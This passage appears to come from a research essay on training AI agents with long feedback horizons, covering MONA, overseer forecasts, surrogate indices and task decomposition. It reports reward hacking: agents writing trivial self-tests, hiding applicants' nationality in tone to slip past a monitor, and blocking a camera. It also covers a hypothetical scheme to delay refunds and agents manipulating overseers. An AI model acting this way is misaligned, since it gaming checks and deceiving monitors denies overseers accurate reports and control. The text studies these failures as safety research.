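| Results in a 30-day month | 7.2 million | 10,000 |
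| Rounds of learning in a year | 8,760 | 12 |

With 7.2 million copies, the one-month tasks would produce as many results as the one-hour tasks, but still in only 12 rounds a year.

The number of rounds matters because an agent learns from its own attempts. In the first round, the shop agent might learn that a wider range of goods sells better. In the second, most of its shops stock a wide range and run out of storage, so it learns to deal with that. Running more copies of the agent in the first round would have given better evidence about the range, but few examples of a full storeroom.

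Extra copies may also yield less information than they seem to. In the simplified model of *sft v rl* (2025), a group of $K$ pass-or-fail attempts at the same prompt carries at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits, or about 13 bits for 10,000 attempts. To get more, the developer needs different tasks as well as more copies.

Starting some copies every day would make results arrive daily, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because each result would come from the agent as it was a month earlier. Older game-playing agents learned from old attempts without trouble, but according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reinforcement learning on language models is very sensitive to stale data.

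The time training takes therefore depends heavily on how many rounds it needs. According to Thinking Machines, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went through 10,400 updates, each using a round of 512 attempts, or 5.3 million attempts in all. At one update a month, that would take 867 years. Larger rounds could reduce the number of updates. On the generous assumption that a round of 10,000 attempts teaches as much as the same attempts spread over about twenty smaller rounds, 532 rounds would be enough. They would take 22 days with one-hour tasks and 44 years with one-month tasks. Even ten rounds of one-month tasks would take ten months.

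### Simulators and old records

Simulation can shorten the wait for feedback. Cotra's report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), describes training in which copies of an agent compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, over episodes that last several years of the agents' own time. Cotra notes that the simulation would have to run much faster than real time to be practical, and that people could take part in only a tiny share of it. In another of her examples, an agent spends a few years of its own time trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person then judges the result. Those years might take a few hours of real time.

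This works well when a computer can reproduce whatever decides the outcome, as it can for a game, a proof or most software. The shop is harder to simulate because the simulator has to predict whether customers will come back next season, and the developer can only learn that from past seasons. Small errors also add up over a long simulation, as they did for Plan C. Training may make this worse if the agent learns to find plans that the simulator scores too highly.

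Old records are another way to avoid waiting. Spotify used them to estimate the value of a recommendation over 60 days, and a business with ten years of accounts already has ten years of results. But records cover only what people tried at the time, so they are least useful for new plans, where long feedback would be most valuable. They are also stale data in the sense described above.

### Scarcity and noise

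Noise makes scarcity worse, because the developer has to average noisy results over more cases. Suppose unrelated events move a shop's monthly profit up or down by about £1,000 (one standard deviation). If a change earns an extra £500 within the month, the effect is twice the standard error when 32 shops make the change and 32 do not. Suppose instead that the £500 arrives at some unknown point during the year, so the developer has to compare annual profits. Twelve months of independent ups and downs have twelve times the variance of one month, so the developer needs 384 shops in each group to detect the effect equally well.

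Shops that all run at once share the same economy, so a thousand shops in a recession provide evidence about only one recession.

Real systems can be harder to learn from than this example. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that when users' tastes shift slowly, an algorithm struggles to learn what effect any single recommendation had. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names health care and robotic manipulation as areas where the need to collect long-horizon data rules out some uses of reinforcement learning.

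However, the twelvefold increase is not a general law. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, explains that spreading one final reward over more decisions does not reveal which of them mattered, but that no fixed formula converts a task's length into an amount of noise. The noise depends heavily on the *baseline*, the expected result that the algorithm subtracts from the actual one. A good baseline for the shop would remove much of the noise by accounting for the season and the state of the economy.

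### A theorem that seems to say length is harmless

Some theory goes further and suggests that long tasks need hardly any more episodes than short ones. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs must grow at least in proportion to their length, even after rescaling rewards so that long episodes can't earn more in total. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong. For episodes of $H$ steps, their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of episodes of order

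$$\frac{|S|^3|A|^3\log^2 H}{\varepsilon^3}\,\log\frac{|S||A|}{\varepsilon}\left(|S|^2|A|\log\frac{H|S|}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Length enters only through logarithms. With ten states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the main term by about 6, compared with 1,000 if the term were proportional to length.

The proof relies on reusing experience. An episode records what followed each action in each state the agent visited, and the algorithm combines these records to work out how other policies would have performed. A longer episode supplies more records, which makes up for the task being harder.

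The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, and that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The main term of the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies that term by 32. This makes the bound too large to be useful for a shop, where every combination of stock, prices and customer messages is a different state. The theorem also puts no useful limit on computation, since the algorithm has to evaluate an enormous set of policies.

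Wang and colleagues count the episodes needed for learning, not the time they take. Their theorem is good evidence against the idea that an episode's length alone makes learning hopeless, but yearly episodes still take twelve times as long as the same number of monthly ones.

### Cotra's effective horizon length

Five years before Ord, Cotra tried to estimate how much computation long horizons require, as part of a forecast of how much it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her *effective horizon length* is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model is an improvement. AI Futures Project writes in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that her report is the first discussion of horizons it knows of.

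She measures the length in *subjective seconds*, or seconds of the model's running time at roughly human speed. It isn't the same as the effective horizon of a discount factor, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and it can differ from the feedback horizon too. A noisy task has a longer effective horizon, because the model needs more data before an improvement shows. Her formula is

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

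Training a model takes an estimated $F \times H \times KP^{\alpha}$ of computation, where $F$ is the computation the model uses per subjective second, $H$ is the effective horizon length, and $P$ is the number of parameters. The term $KP^{\alpha}$ estimates how many horizons' worth of data a model of that size needs. The computation needed for training is therefore proportional to $H$.

Cotra considers a small model that learns to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does. With a one-hour horizon, she estimates that training it would take about $2\times10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, or $200 million at 2020 prices. By the same formula, a one-second horizon would cost about $56,000 and a 30-day horizon $144 billion. For a transformative model, she considers any horizon from one second to several years plausible. Her median estimate of the computation needed rises from about $10^{31}$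 to about $10^{38}$ operations across that range, and she calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

She also gave reasons why the horizon might turn out shorter. Overseers might reward early behaviour that they expect to pay off, developers might build long decisions out of short ones, and skills might carry over from short tasks. Later sections take these up. Her remaining reason concerns cost alone. An agent may need very little long-horizon learning, even on a long task. Suppose that 999 parts in 1,000 of what it must learn have a horizon of one step, such as how to move its limbs, and the last part has a horizon of 10,000 steps, such as which direction to walk in. The average is

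$$\frac{999\times 1+1\times 10{,}000}{1{,}000}\approx 11 \text{ steps}$$

Cotra was unsure how well this toy calculation describes real training. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found her forecasts had underestimated the yearly growth in effective computation, a measure of how much training developers can afford.

### How far cost holds developers back

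When a program can check the result, cost does little to limit feedback on tasks that take hours, and probably on tasks that take days. The main expense is computation, which keeps getting cheaper, and thousands of rounds fit into a year or two if each takes about an hour. A later section covers how long training episodes have already become.

The restraint is much stronger on tasks that take months in the real world and that nobody can simulate well. Developers can pay to run more copies of the agent at once, but they can't pay for more rounds of training, and there are soon too few comparable cases for the copies to work on. A developer who trained the shop agent only on real year-end profits would get one round a year, and the model would probably be obsolete before the second. Developers are therefore unlikely to use this method to teach an agent from scratch how to run a business.

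But developers can train an agent on short tasks until it is competent and then add a few rounds of late results, or train it on old records. Cotra's average suggests that mixing short tasks with late results could be affordable even when the late results are very expensive. High costs limit how much long-horizon feedback a developer can use, but a small amount may still be worth paying for. If ten rounds are enough to improve a capable model noticeably, they may also be enough to reinforce something like the refund scheme.

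## Can an overseer's forecast replace the outcome?

Waiting until December for the shop's results is slow and expensive, so the overseer could try to predict them in January. If the predictions were perfect, the agent would lose nothing by having a feedback horizon of zero. The *long-run value* of an action is the reward it brings immediately plus the most the agent can expect to earn afterwards. If the overseer knows this value for every available action, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action earns as much as any agent could. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for MONA, and it follows from the standard theory of reinforcement learning.

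So if training works as intended, the capability cost of using forecasts comes from errors in the forecasts.

### How wrong can the forecasts be?

Let $Q(a)$ be the true long-run value of action $a$, and let $\hat{Q}(a)$ be the overseer's forecast of it, which is never off by more than $e$. The agent picks an action $\hat{a}$ instead of the best action $a^*$ only if the forecast for $\hat{a}$ is at least as high. Therefore

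$$Q(a^*) \;\le\; \hat{Q}(a^*) + e \;\le\; \hat{Q}(\hat{a}) + e \;\le\; Q(\hat{a}) + 2e$$

Each decision loses at most $2e$ in value, so $T$ decisions lose at most $2eT$. The losses add up but don't compound, because the true value of each action assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards. The loss from a bad stock order in March counts only once, and April's forecasts start from the shop's actual state at that point.

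In the earlier choice between Plan A and Plan B, Plan B earns £3,000 less than Plan A in January but £17,000 more over the other eleven months. An agent trained on January's profit plus the overseer's forecast picks Plan B if the overseer puts its later advantage above £3,000. The overseer can therefore underestimate that advantage by up to £14,000, or about four-fifths, before the agent chooses wrongly.

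An overseer's forecast must be more accurate when the options are close in value. Plan C, which looked better than it was, earns 40 less than Plan A over the year. If the overseer overrates Plan C by 50, the agent chooses it, but an error of 50 about Plan B doesn't change the agent's choice. Errors that affect every option equally are harmless, so an overseer who expects a boom and overrates all three plans by 500 still ranks them correctly.

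Small errors can add up when there are many decisions. If forecasts about daily choices are off by up to £5, the loss over a year could be as much as £3,650. The real loss will usually be smaller, because on most days the best option is probably ahead by more than £10, so the error doesn't change the choice.

A bigger worry is that the bound depends on the largest forecast error rather than the typical one, and training searches for actions that score well. Suppose the agent can choose among 1,000 equally good stock orders, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of about £100. The highest-rated order will look roughly £320 better than it is. This does no harm while the orders are equally good, but if the overseer badly overrates one terrible order, training will tend to find it. An agent that writes a misleading case for its own proposal makes this worse by causing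 the error itself.

### How MONA combines reward and forecast

At each step $i$, a MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, such as today's revenue, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which covers everything after that. The method requires few changes to ordinary training. The developer collects episodes as usual, splits them into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual training algorithm.

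The overseer can take a long time over each forecast, because training does not have to happen while the agent is working. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that forecasts could come from prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen, or even research projects. The agent can also explain its proposal before the forecast, though this gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer. The overseer must not base the forecast on what happened after the action.

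A developer who doesn't trust the overseer to forecast the whole year can let the agent learn from a few steps of real results and use the forecast for the rest. In slightly simplified notation, the agent then maximises

$$r^I_i + \gamma r^I_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{M-1} r^I_{i+M-1} + r^A$$

where $r^A$ now covers only what comes after those $M$ steps. Setting $M = 1$ gives standard MONA, and setting $M$ to the length of the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning. As a rule, a larger $M$ makes the agent more capable and multi-step reward hacking more likely.

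The rule has exceptions, as the shop shows. Suppose the overseer recognises only a quarter of Plan B's later advantage.

| Months of real profit counted ($M$) | Plan B's lead over Plan A in those months | True later advantage | Advantage the overseer credits | Plan that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | 170 | 42.5 | B |
| 2 | −60 | 200 | 50 | A |
| 3 | −40 | 180 | 45 | B |

Extending the horizon from one month to two makes the agent choose worse, because the horizon now includes the full cost of the investment, while all of the benefit still has to come from the overseer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which the same thing happens: an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They also point out that an agent can find a hack longer than $M$ steps by chance if the first part happens to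 be rewarded within the window.

### Six ways to build approval

Approval can depend to different degrees on real or simulated results. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, listed here from roughly safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Judging a stock order in the shop |
|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The overseer asks whether the order would help if they ran the shop from here |
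| 2. Predicts the value of the action if the agent carries on | The overseer asks whether the order will help the agent, without seeing what it does next |
| 3. Asks a stronger predictor | Traders bet on the year-end profit if the order goes ahead |
| 4. Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The overseer runs a simulated shop until December and looks at the profit |
| 5. Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent runs the simulated shop until December |
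| 6. Lets the agent finish the task for real | The agent runs the real shop until December, and the overseer shares out credit as ordinary reinforcement learning would |

The last method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning and has none of MONA's safety benefit. The first can lead the overseer to reject a plan that the agent would carry out well, because the overseer forecasts their own performance instead of the agent's. Suppose the overseer would run the expanded shop badly and earn only £1,000 a month from March onwards under Plan B. Plan B would then bring in £6,000 over the year, compared with £12,000 for Plan A, so the overseer rejects it. Their forecast of their own performance is correct, but the agent would have earned £26,000 under Plan B.

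Even so, this kind of approval can produce an agent that outperforms the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of each action when an expert takes over afterwards, the trained agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. At every step, the agent can take an action the expert would not have thought of but would rate highly. They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than inventing and carrying out a better one.

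### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both kinds of agent received the same scores, and they differed only in how far back training credited earlier actions for those scores.

In the first experiment, the agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. It read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but the researchers did not ask it to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code scored higher if it passed more of the agent's own tests, with a penalty for length. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer because the model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it otherwise.

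After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but did better on the thorough tests, so on this task the safer method improved capability by the owner's real standard.

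A trivial test can be correct, so the result probably depended on the scorer rewarding more than correctness. Lindner told Filan that the scoring model probably gave slightly higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. His team had not tried a scorer that judged correctness alone.

In the second experiment, the agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and comparing income with expenses gave that answer 70% of the time. The agent scored one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong answer, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored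 nationality.

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described one Welsh teacher's finances in favourable terms. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned about the same figures. Changing the nationality labels across the data sharply reduced its score. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the labels did not affect its score.

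The overseer contributed very little here. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded references to nationality, yet the ordinary agent still hid them in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality. The experiment is good evidence that blocking credit from the second step prevents the hidden code, but it is little evidence about forecasting, because the monitor's score involved almost no foresight.

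The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, varied the quality of the forecast. An agent on a 4×4 grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns a point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. The researchers worked out the ideal behaviour, used the long-run values of that behaviour as the approval, and added random errors of different sizes. They also varied the number of steps, $M$, over which the agent optimised.

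With perfect approval, the one-step agent did what the researchers wanted, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. As approval became noisier, the one-step agent failed more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. But even with large errors in the approval, some intermediate horizons gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval, agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task, although they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

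In one test, the researchers started an agent from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed this behavior about as quickly as it taught the task from scratch. So MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack. In a second test, blocking the camera required more boxes, and the agent could safely use a longer horizon. To take advantage of this, a developer would need to know how complicated the easiest hack is, and in practice no developer does.

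These experiments support the safety argument better than they support the claim that forecasts can replace outcomes. The language-model tasks had only two steps. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers derived the approval from a solution they had already computed, and an overseer who had such a solution would have little need for the agent.

### When approval depends on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that draws on results. In the loan task, they replaced the rating of the summary with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made a decision. They used the result of that decision as the approval. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the hint unintentionally affected the fixed copy's decisions. Although the agent trained on only one step at a time, the trial run brought the later reward into that step.

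A prediction market could cause the same problem without simulating anything. Traders who notice the hidden hint will bet on a high score, because the hint leads to one. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing why traders bet that way.

Filan and Lindner discussed the danger of an overseer who can tell that a plan will score well but can't tell why. An overseer who doesn't realise that the plan will score well gives it no special credit, and one who understands why it will can reject it. Lindner thinks the dangerous case is uncommon when a person works through a plan step by step, though he accepts that a market could be an example.

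Filan suggested another case, in which the agent hands the work to another optimiser, such as a program or a company. Suppose the shop agent proposes hiring a marketing firm and paying it a share of the year-end profit. The overseer may correctly predict that the reported profit will rise, and approve. They may not foresee that the firm will sell to customers who intend to return the goods in January.

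### Heath's learned overseer

Real overseers don't have perfect forecasts, so Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to learn the approval from examples. He trained one model to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Source of the figures |
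|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | Data released with MONA |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | Data released with MONA |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | Heath's own pilot |

The figures don't show that an imperfect overseer caused the fall from 99.9% to 11.9%. The best pilot run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the agents in the first two rows, and most pilot settings had only one run. Heath attributes the low figure to too little training. A fair comparison would train an agent with perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps.

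For the same reason, the 0% hacking figure is weak evidence. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes is harder than pushing in one, so an agent that rarely manages the simple task has little chance to cheat. Heath's method also needs examples labelled as hacking, which MONA was meant to do without.

### Who should predict the consequences?

Two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah (later MONA's senior author), debated in 2020 whether training on forecasts could be competitive. Ngo's main objection was that the overseer has to do the hardest part of the job. A short program can determine who won a game of Go, and the agent can then work out which moves helped. But an overseer who has to rate every move in advance must already understand the game at the level the agent is meant to reach. Ngo thought training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades.

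He gave the example of an agent that sends an email. An overseer who must judge it immediately has to guess how the recipient will react. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give no reward for the email itself and reward the agent when a good reply arrives. The algorithm then assigns credit for that reward to the earlier decision to send the email.

Shah replied that somebody always has to predict the outcome. Nobody can wait a century to reward one action, so for some tasks the choice is between predictions by the overseer and predictions by an agent whose goals nobody can yet trust. He also thought that a slightly wrong reward is much more likely than a slightly wrong approval to favour gaining power or resources. These help the agent collect more reward later, whereas the overseer would have to approve of the steps that lead to them.

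In the email example, forecasts also have an advantage over outcomes. A forecast may be biased, but it isn't affected by the luck in any particular reply. Suppose one style of email gets a good reply 30% of the time and another 20% of the time. The developer needs about 150 emails in each style before the difference is twice its standard error, while an overseer who knows which style is better can say so after reading one of each. Outcomes have the advantage when the overseer doesn't know which style is better, which may be most of the time for new kinds of work.

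Shah suggested that the overseer could also wait until the end and then rate each action separately in light of everything that happened. Ngo agreed that this would make the agent more competitive, but pointed out that it brings back the danger. If ten actions together fool the overseer into thinking the final result is excellent, an overseer who looks at the result first will approve all ten. A shop overseer who reviews the year's orders in January could make the same mistake if the accounts don't yet show the refunds.

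Ngo also argued that myopic training has no special power of its own, because a developer can convert any approval function into an ordinary reward. If $M(s,a)$ is the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ is the situation that follows, the reward

$$R = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

makes a far-sighted agent prefer exactly the same actions as the myopic one. Shah saw no reason to do this, since the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit and the far-sighted agent would have to work it out again. The conversion also fails if the agent can influence the overseer or the scoring, as Ngo acknowledged. A far-sighted agent would then have a reason to seek out situations in which it can raise its score, and MONA is meant to remove that reason.

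Ngo also gave the example of an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and if they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence them before the agent has written it. Ngo concluded that a forecast detailed enough to make the agent competitive would also pass on the manipulation. When Filan later put this example to Lindner, Lindner accepted that an agent which already plans this way could score well under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to produce one.

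Shah and Ngo came close to agreeing on what the answer depends on. Shah expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for example because it is a slower system that uses several AI models to split hard questions into easier ones. The trained agent would then be better than any human but not its overseer. He conceded that an agent that overtakes its overseer would probably need feedback focused on consequences. Ngo doubted that any overseer strong enough to train a competitive agent could avoid judging actions by their consequences, and he thought it would then be easier to look at the actual consequences.

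### Context and Move 37

A capable overseer may still lack information that the agent has. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes imagines that an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper the steel. This might be the right question, but the overseer can't tell without knowing most of what the agent has learned about the design. The overseer has to recognise it as better than a thousand other sensible-looking questions, because the agent has no reason to prefer it except the overseer's approval. Byrnes thinks that either the agent will do worse than the overseer would have done alone, or the overseer will have to repeat much of the project.

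He expects the agent to be particularly bad at gathering information. Suppose it proposes to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of a rule. The purchase is worthwhile only if the agent is unsure, but the overseer can't see what the agent knows. So training will favour purchases that look as if they would clear up confusion, whether or not the agent is confused.

These are serious problems for $M = 1$, but a slightly longer window should reduce the second, because information often proves useful within a few steps. If the shop agent spends £20 on testing an advertisement and uses the answer the same week, a one-week window rewards the test without any forecast. The overseer can also read the agent's notes, or consult another copy of the model that has read them. This takes less work than repeating the project, but the overseer then depends on records that the agent wrote.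 Byrnes thinks that current systems may lose no capability from short feedback horizons, or may even gain some, but that the loss will grow as AI systems get better at working things out for themselves.

Some good actions have reasons that no overseer understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues gave AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example, but Filan, who follows computer Go, considers it a poor one. When AlphaGo's opponent, Lee Sedol, saw the move, he thought about it for a long time instead of dismissing it, and the commentators soon seemed to follow some of the idea. A strong amateur would probably have rated the move badly, but Filan thinks one of the best professionals might have rated it well.

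He suggests that some of the opening moves discovered by later Go programs are better examples. They look wrong to a human player until about ten moves later, when it becomes clear why the obvious replies fail. A typical game lasts about 200 moves, but an agent with a ten-move window and a good human forecast after that might find many of these openings. To check this, Filan proposed training a Go agent with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, then measuring how far the agent surpasses the amateur. Lindner welcomed the idea. The result would be better evidence of how much capability is lost than any of the experiments above, because Go has an exact score and the agent has plenty of room to improve.

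Lindner still hopes that MONA could go well beyond human ability, because people often recognise good ideas they would not have had themselves. He says he regularly reads research proposals that he finds excellent and could not have written. This is a reason for optimism about research proposals, but it applies less well to the aeroplane bolts, where recognising a good idea is the hard part.

### Forecasts learned from past outcomes

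A developer who doesn't trust anyone's judgement could use statistics instead. Economists have a method for predicting the long-term effect of a policy from its early results. Susan Athey and colleagues call the prediction a *surrogate index*. An analyst takes old records that contain both early signs and final outcomes, and estimates

$$\text{index}(s) = E[\text{final outcome} \mid \text{early signs} = s]$$

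For a new policy, the analyst measures only the early signs and looks up the predicted outcome. Spotify's 60-day podcast score used a similar idea.

In the shop, the early signs might be the first month's repeat orders, complaints and reviews. Suppose old records from many shops show that each extra customer who orders twice in the first month is associated with £40 more profit over the year. The agent spends £200 on sturdier packaging and gains ten such customers. The index credits the agent with £400 after one month, so training favours the packaging without waiting until December or needing an overseer who understands packaging.

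The method relies on two assumptions. The early signs must capture every way the action affects the final outcome, and the link between the signs and the outcome must be the same now as in the records. The first assumption fails if the agent stops updating the shop's software, because the first month's orders don't show the risk. Training can make the second fail. In the old records, repeat customers came back because they liked the shop, but an agent that earns £40 of credit for each repeat customer may learn to send out £5 vouchers that bring people back once and never again.

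An economist uses the index to evaluate a policy somebody has already chosen, but training searches for actions that raise it. Even if the index is accurate on average, it may be badly wrong about an action that no shop in the records took.

Learned forecasts can also bring back multi-step reward hacking. Suppose the developer adds the shops' accounting settings to the early signs, and some shops in the records delayed their refunds and reported £500 more profit as a result. The index will credit the March change with £500. After the £5 it costs in takings, the change earns the agent £495, the same as it would earn from training on the year-end figure. A human overseer would have seen no point in delaying the refunds, but the index credits the change because delayed refunds went with higher reported profit in the records.

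If the records all predate the agent and the developer never updates the index, the agent can learn only hacks that somebody has already used, or similar ones. However, the index will become less accurate as the agent moves into situations the records don't cover. The obvious remedy is to update the index every year with the agent's own results, but this is ordinary outcome feedback with a year's delay, because a hack that the agent finds by accident in one year will raise the index for the same behaviour in the next.

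No useful forecast can be completely independent of outcomes. Even a human shopkeeper's judgement comes from earlier Decembers. The developer can still show the index to an overseer as evidence, and let the overseer approve only actions whose benefits they can explain. This would block the refund scheme and allow the sturdier packaging. It would also block good actions that nobody can explain, so it gives up some of the capability the statistics were supposed to provide.

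## Can a long task be split into short ones that are judged separately?

Nobody can tell in January whether the agent's plan for the shop will work by December, but an overseer might avoid having to predict this by splitting the work into smaller tasks. A competent person can tell within minutes whether a product description is accurate, or whether the agent picked the cheapest courier. If the whole year's work consisted of tasks like these, a developer could train agents on each one with a feedback horizon of hours, and the owner would lose nothing.

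### Factored cognition, amplification and bounded services

Ought calls this kind of decomposition *factored cognition*. Its main example is a literature review. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help them searches for studies and asks the same questions about each one, such as whether it was a randomised trial and whether it tested people like them. Then they summarise the studies that pass. A second person can check any of these answers without reading the other studies or waiting to see whether the supplements work. Ought thinks engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope for a similar reason. They understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, so they didn't need to have seen similar telescopes succeed.

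In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed *iterated amplification*, a training method based on this idea. A person starts with a question too hard for the current model, such as whether the shop should expand. They split it into smaller questions about the cost of a new website, the likely number of extra visitors and the space in the storeroom. Copies of the model answer these, and the person combines the answers. The person and the copies together do better than the model alone, so the developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly. The next round starts with this improved model. If every question splits into five, after six rounds one answer can stand in for $5^6 = 15{,}625$ small ones.

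The model never learns from what happened to the shop, because it is always trained to produce an answer that somebody assembled from smaller answers. The 2018 paper tried the method only on simple algorithmic tasks, according to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which applied a version of it to novels.

Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* proposes dividing up jobs instead of questions. The shop's owner would use separate services for translation, bookkeeping and delivery, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent running the shop. Ought places this between process and outcome feedback, because each service has a clear role but its developer trains it on results. Those results can arrive soon. A delivery service can learn from whether this week's parcels reached their customers, without its training reward depending on the shop's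 profit in December.

### What has to be true for this to work

Splitting a long task works if somebody can specify the subtasks, an overseer can judge each one separately, and doing each one well means the whole task is done well. In the shop, "answer this customer's question about sizes" meets all three conditions. "Find out why sales fell" is hard to specify in advance, because each thing the agent learns changes what it should look at next. An overseer can't judge a large stock order separately, because its value depends on next month's advertising.

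Judging each part separately can also give the wrong answer about whether the parts will succeed or fail together. Suppose Plan B, which earns the owner an extra £14,000 over the year, consists of a better website and a wider range of goods. The split below is invented.

| Change to the shop | Effect on the year's profit |
|---|---|
| Better website only | −£2,000 |
| Wider range only | −£3,000 |
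| Both | +£14,000 |

An overseer who judges each proposal as if nothing else in the shop will change rejects both. To approve them, the overseer has to know about the combined plan, which means someone has to have thought of it.

Judging subtasks separately blocks the refund scheme for the same reason. If one agent keeps the accounts and another handles sales, and the overseer scores each on its own work, the accounts agent gains nothing from delaying refunds. So splitting the task can prevent the agents from learning a multi-step hack, but it can also prevent them from learning a good plan with the same structure.

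### The arithmetic of a hundred steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the task. If failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Splitting the task among 100 agents doesn't change this figure, but it makes errors cheaper to correct. Let three copies of the model do each step, and take the answer that at least two of them give. The step now succeeds with probability

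$$0.99^3 + 3(0.99)^2(0.01) \approx 0.9997$$

and all 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time. This triples the cost. Running the undivided task three times costs the same but helps much less. Each complete run is right 37% of the time, so at least two of the three are right only 30% of the time.

The 97% figure holds only if the copies make independent errors, and copies of one model often misread the same instruction in the same way. If half of the errors are shared by all three copies, voting raises the success rate only to about 60%. Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model usually gets wrong. If each copy has a 40% chance of getting the step right, the majority is right 35% of the time.

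Voting on the steps also can't repair a wrong division of the task. If the plan for expanding the shop leaves out storage, the agents can carry out every listed step correctly and end up with goods they have nowhere to put. If the division is right 80% of the time, voting on the steps can't raise the success rate above 80%. The copies could vote on the division too, but if a plan with a hidden flaw looks good to one copy, it will probably look good to the others.

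In many tasks, a mistake does less damage than this arithmetic implies. The shop can still have a good year after one rude reply to a customer, and an agent that notices a mistake can often correct it.

### A million steps with a known plan

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme test of voting, which applied a system called MAKER to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Language models working alone had reliably solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

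MAKER gives each move to a new agent. The agent sees the current position, the previous move and a description of the overall strategy, and answers with the next move and the resulting position. The system collects answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and the wrong votes all go to a single alternative, the probability of getting all $s$ moves right is

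$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

The formula gives these chances of solving the whole puzzle:

| Lead required ($k$) | 1% of votes wrong | 0.1% of votes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | Practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

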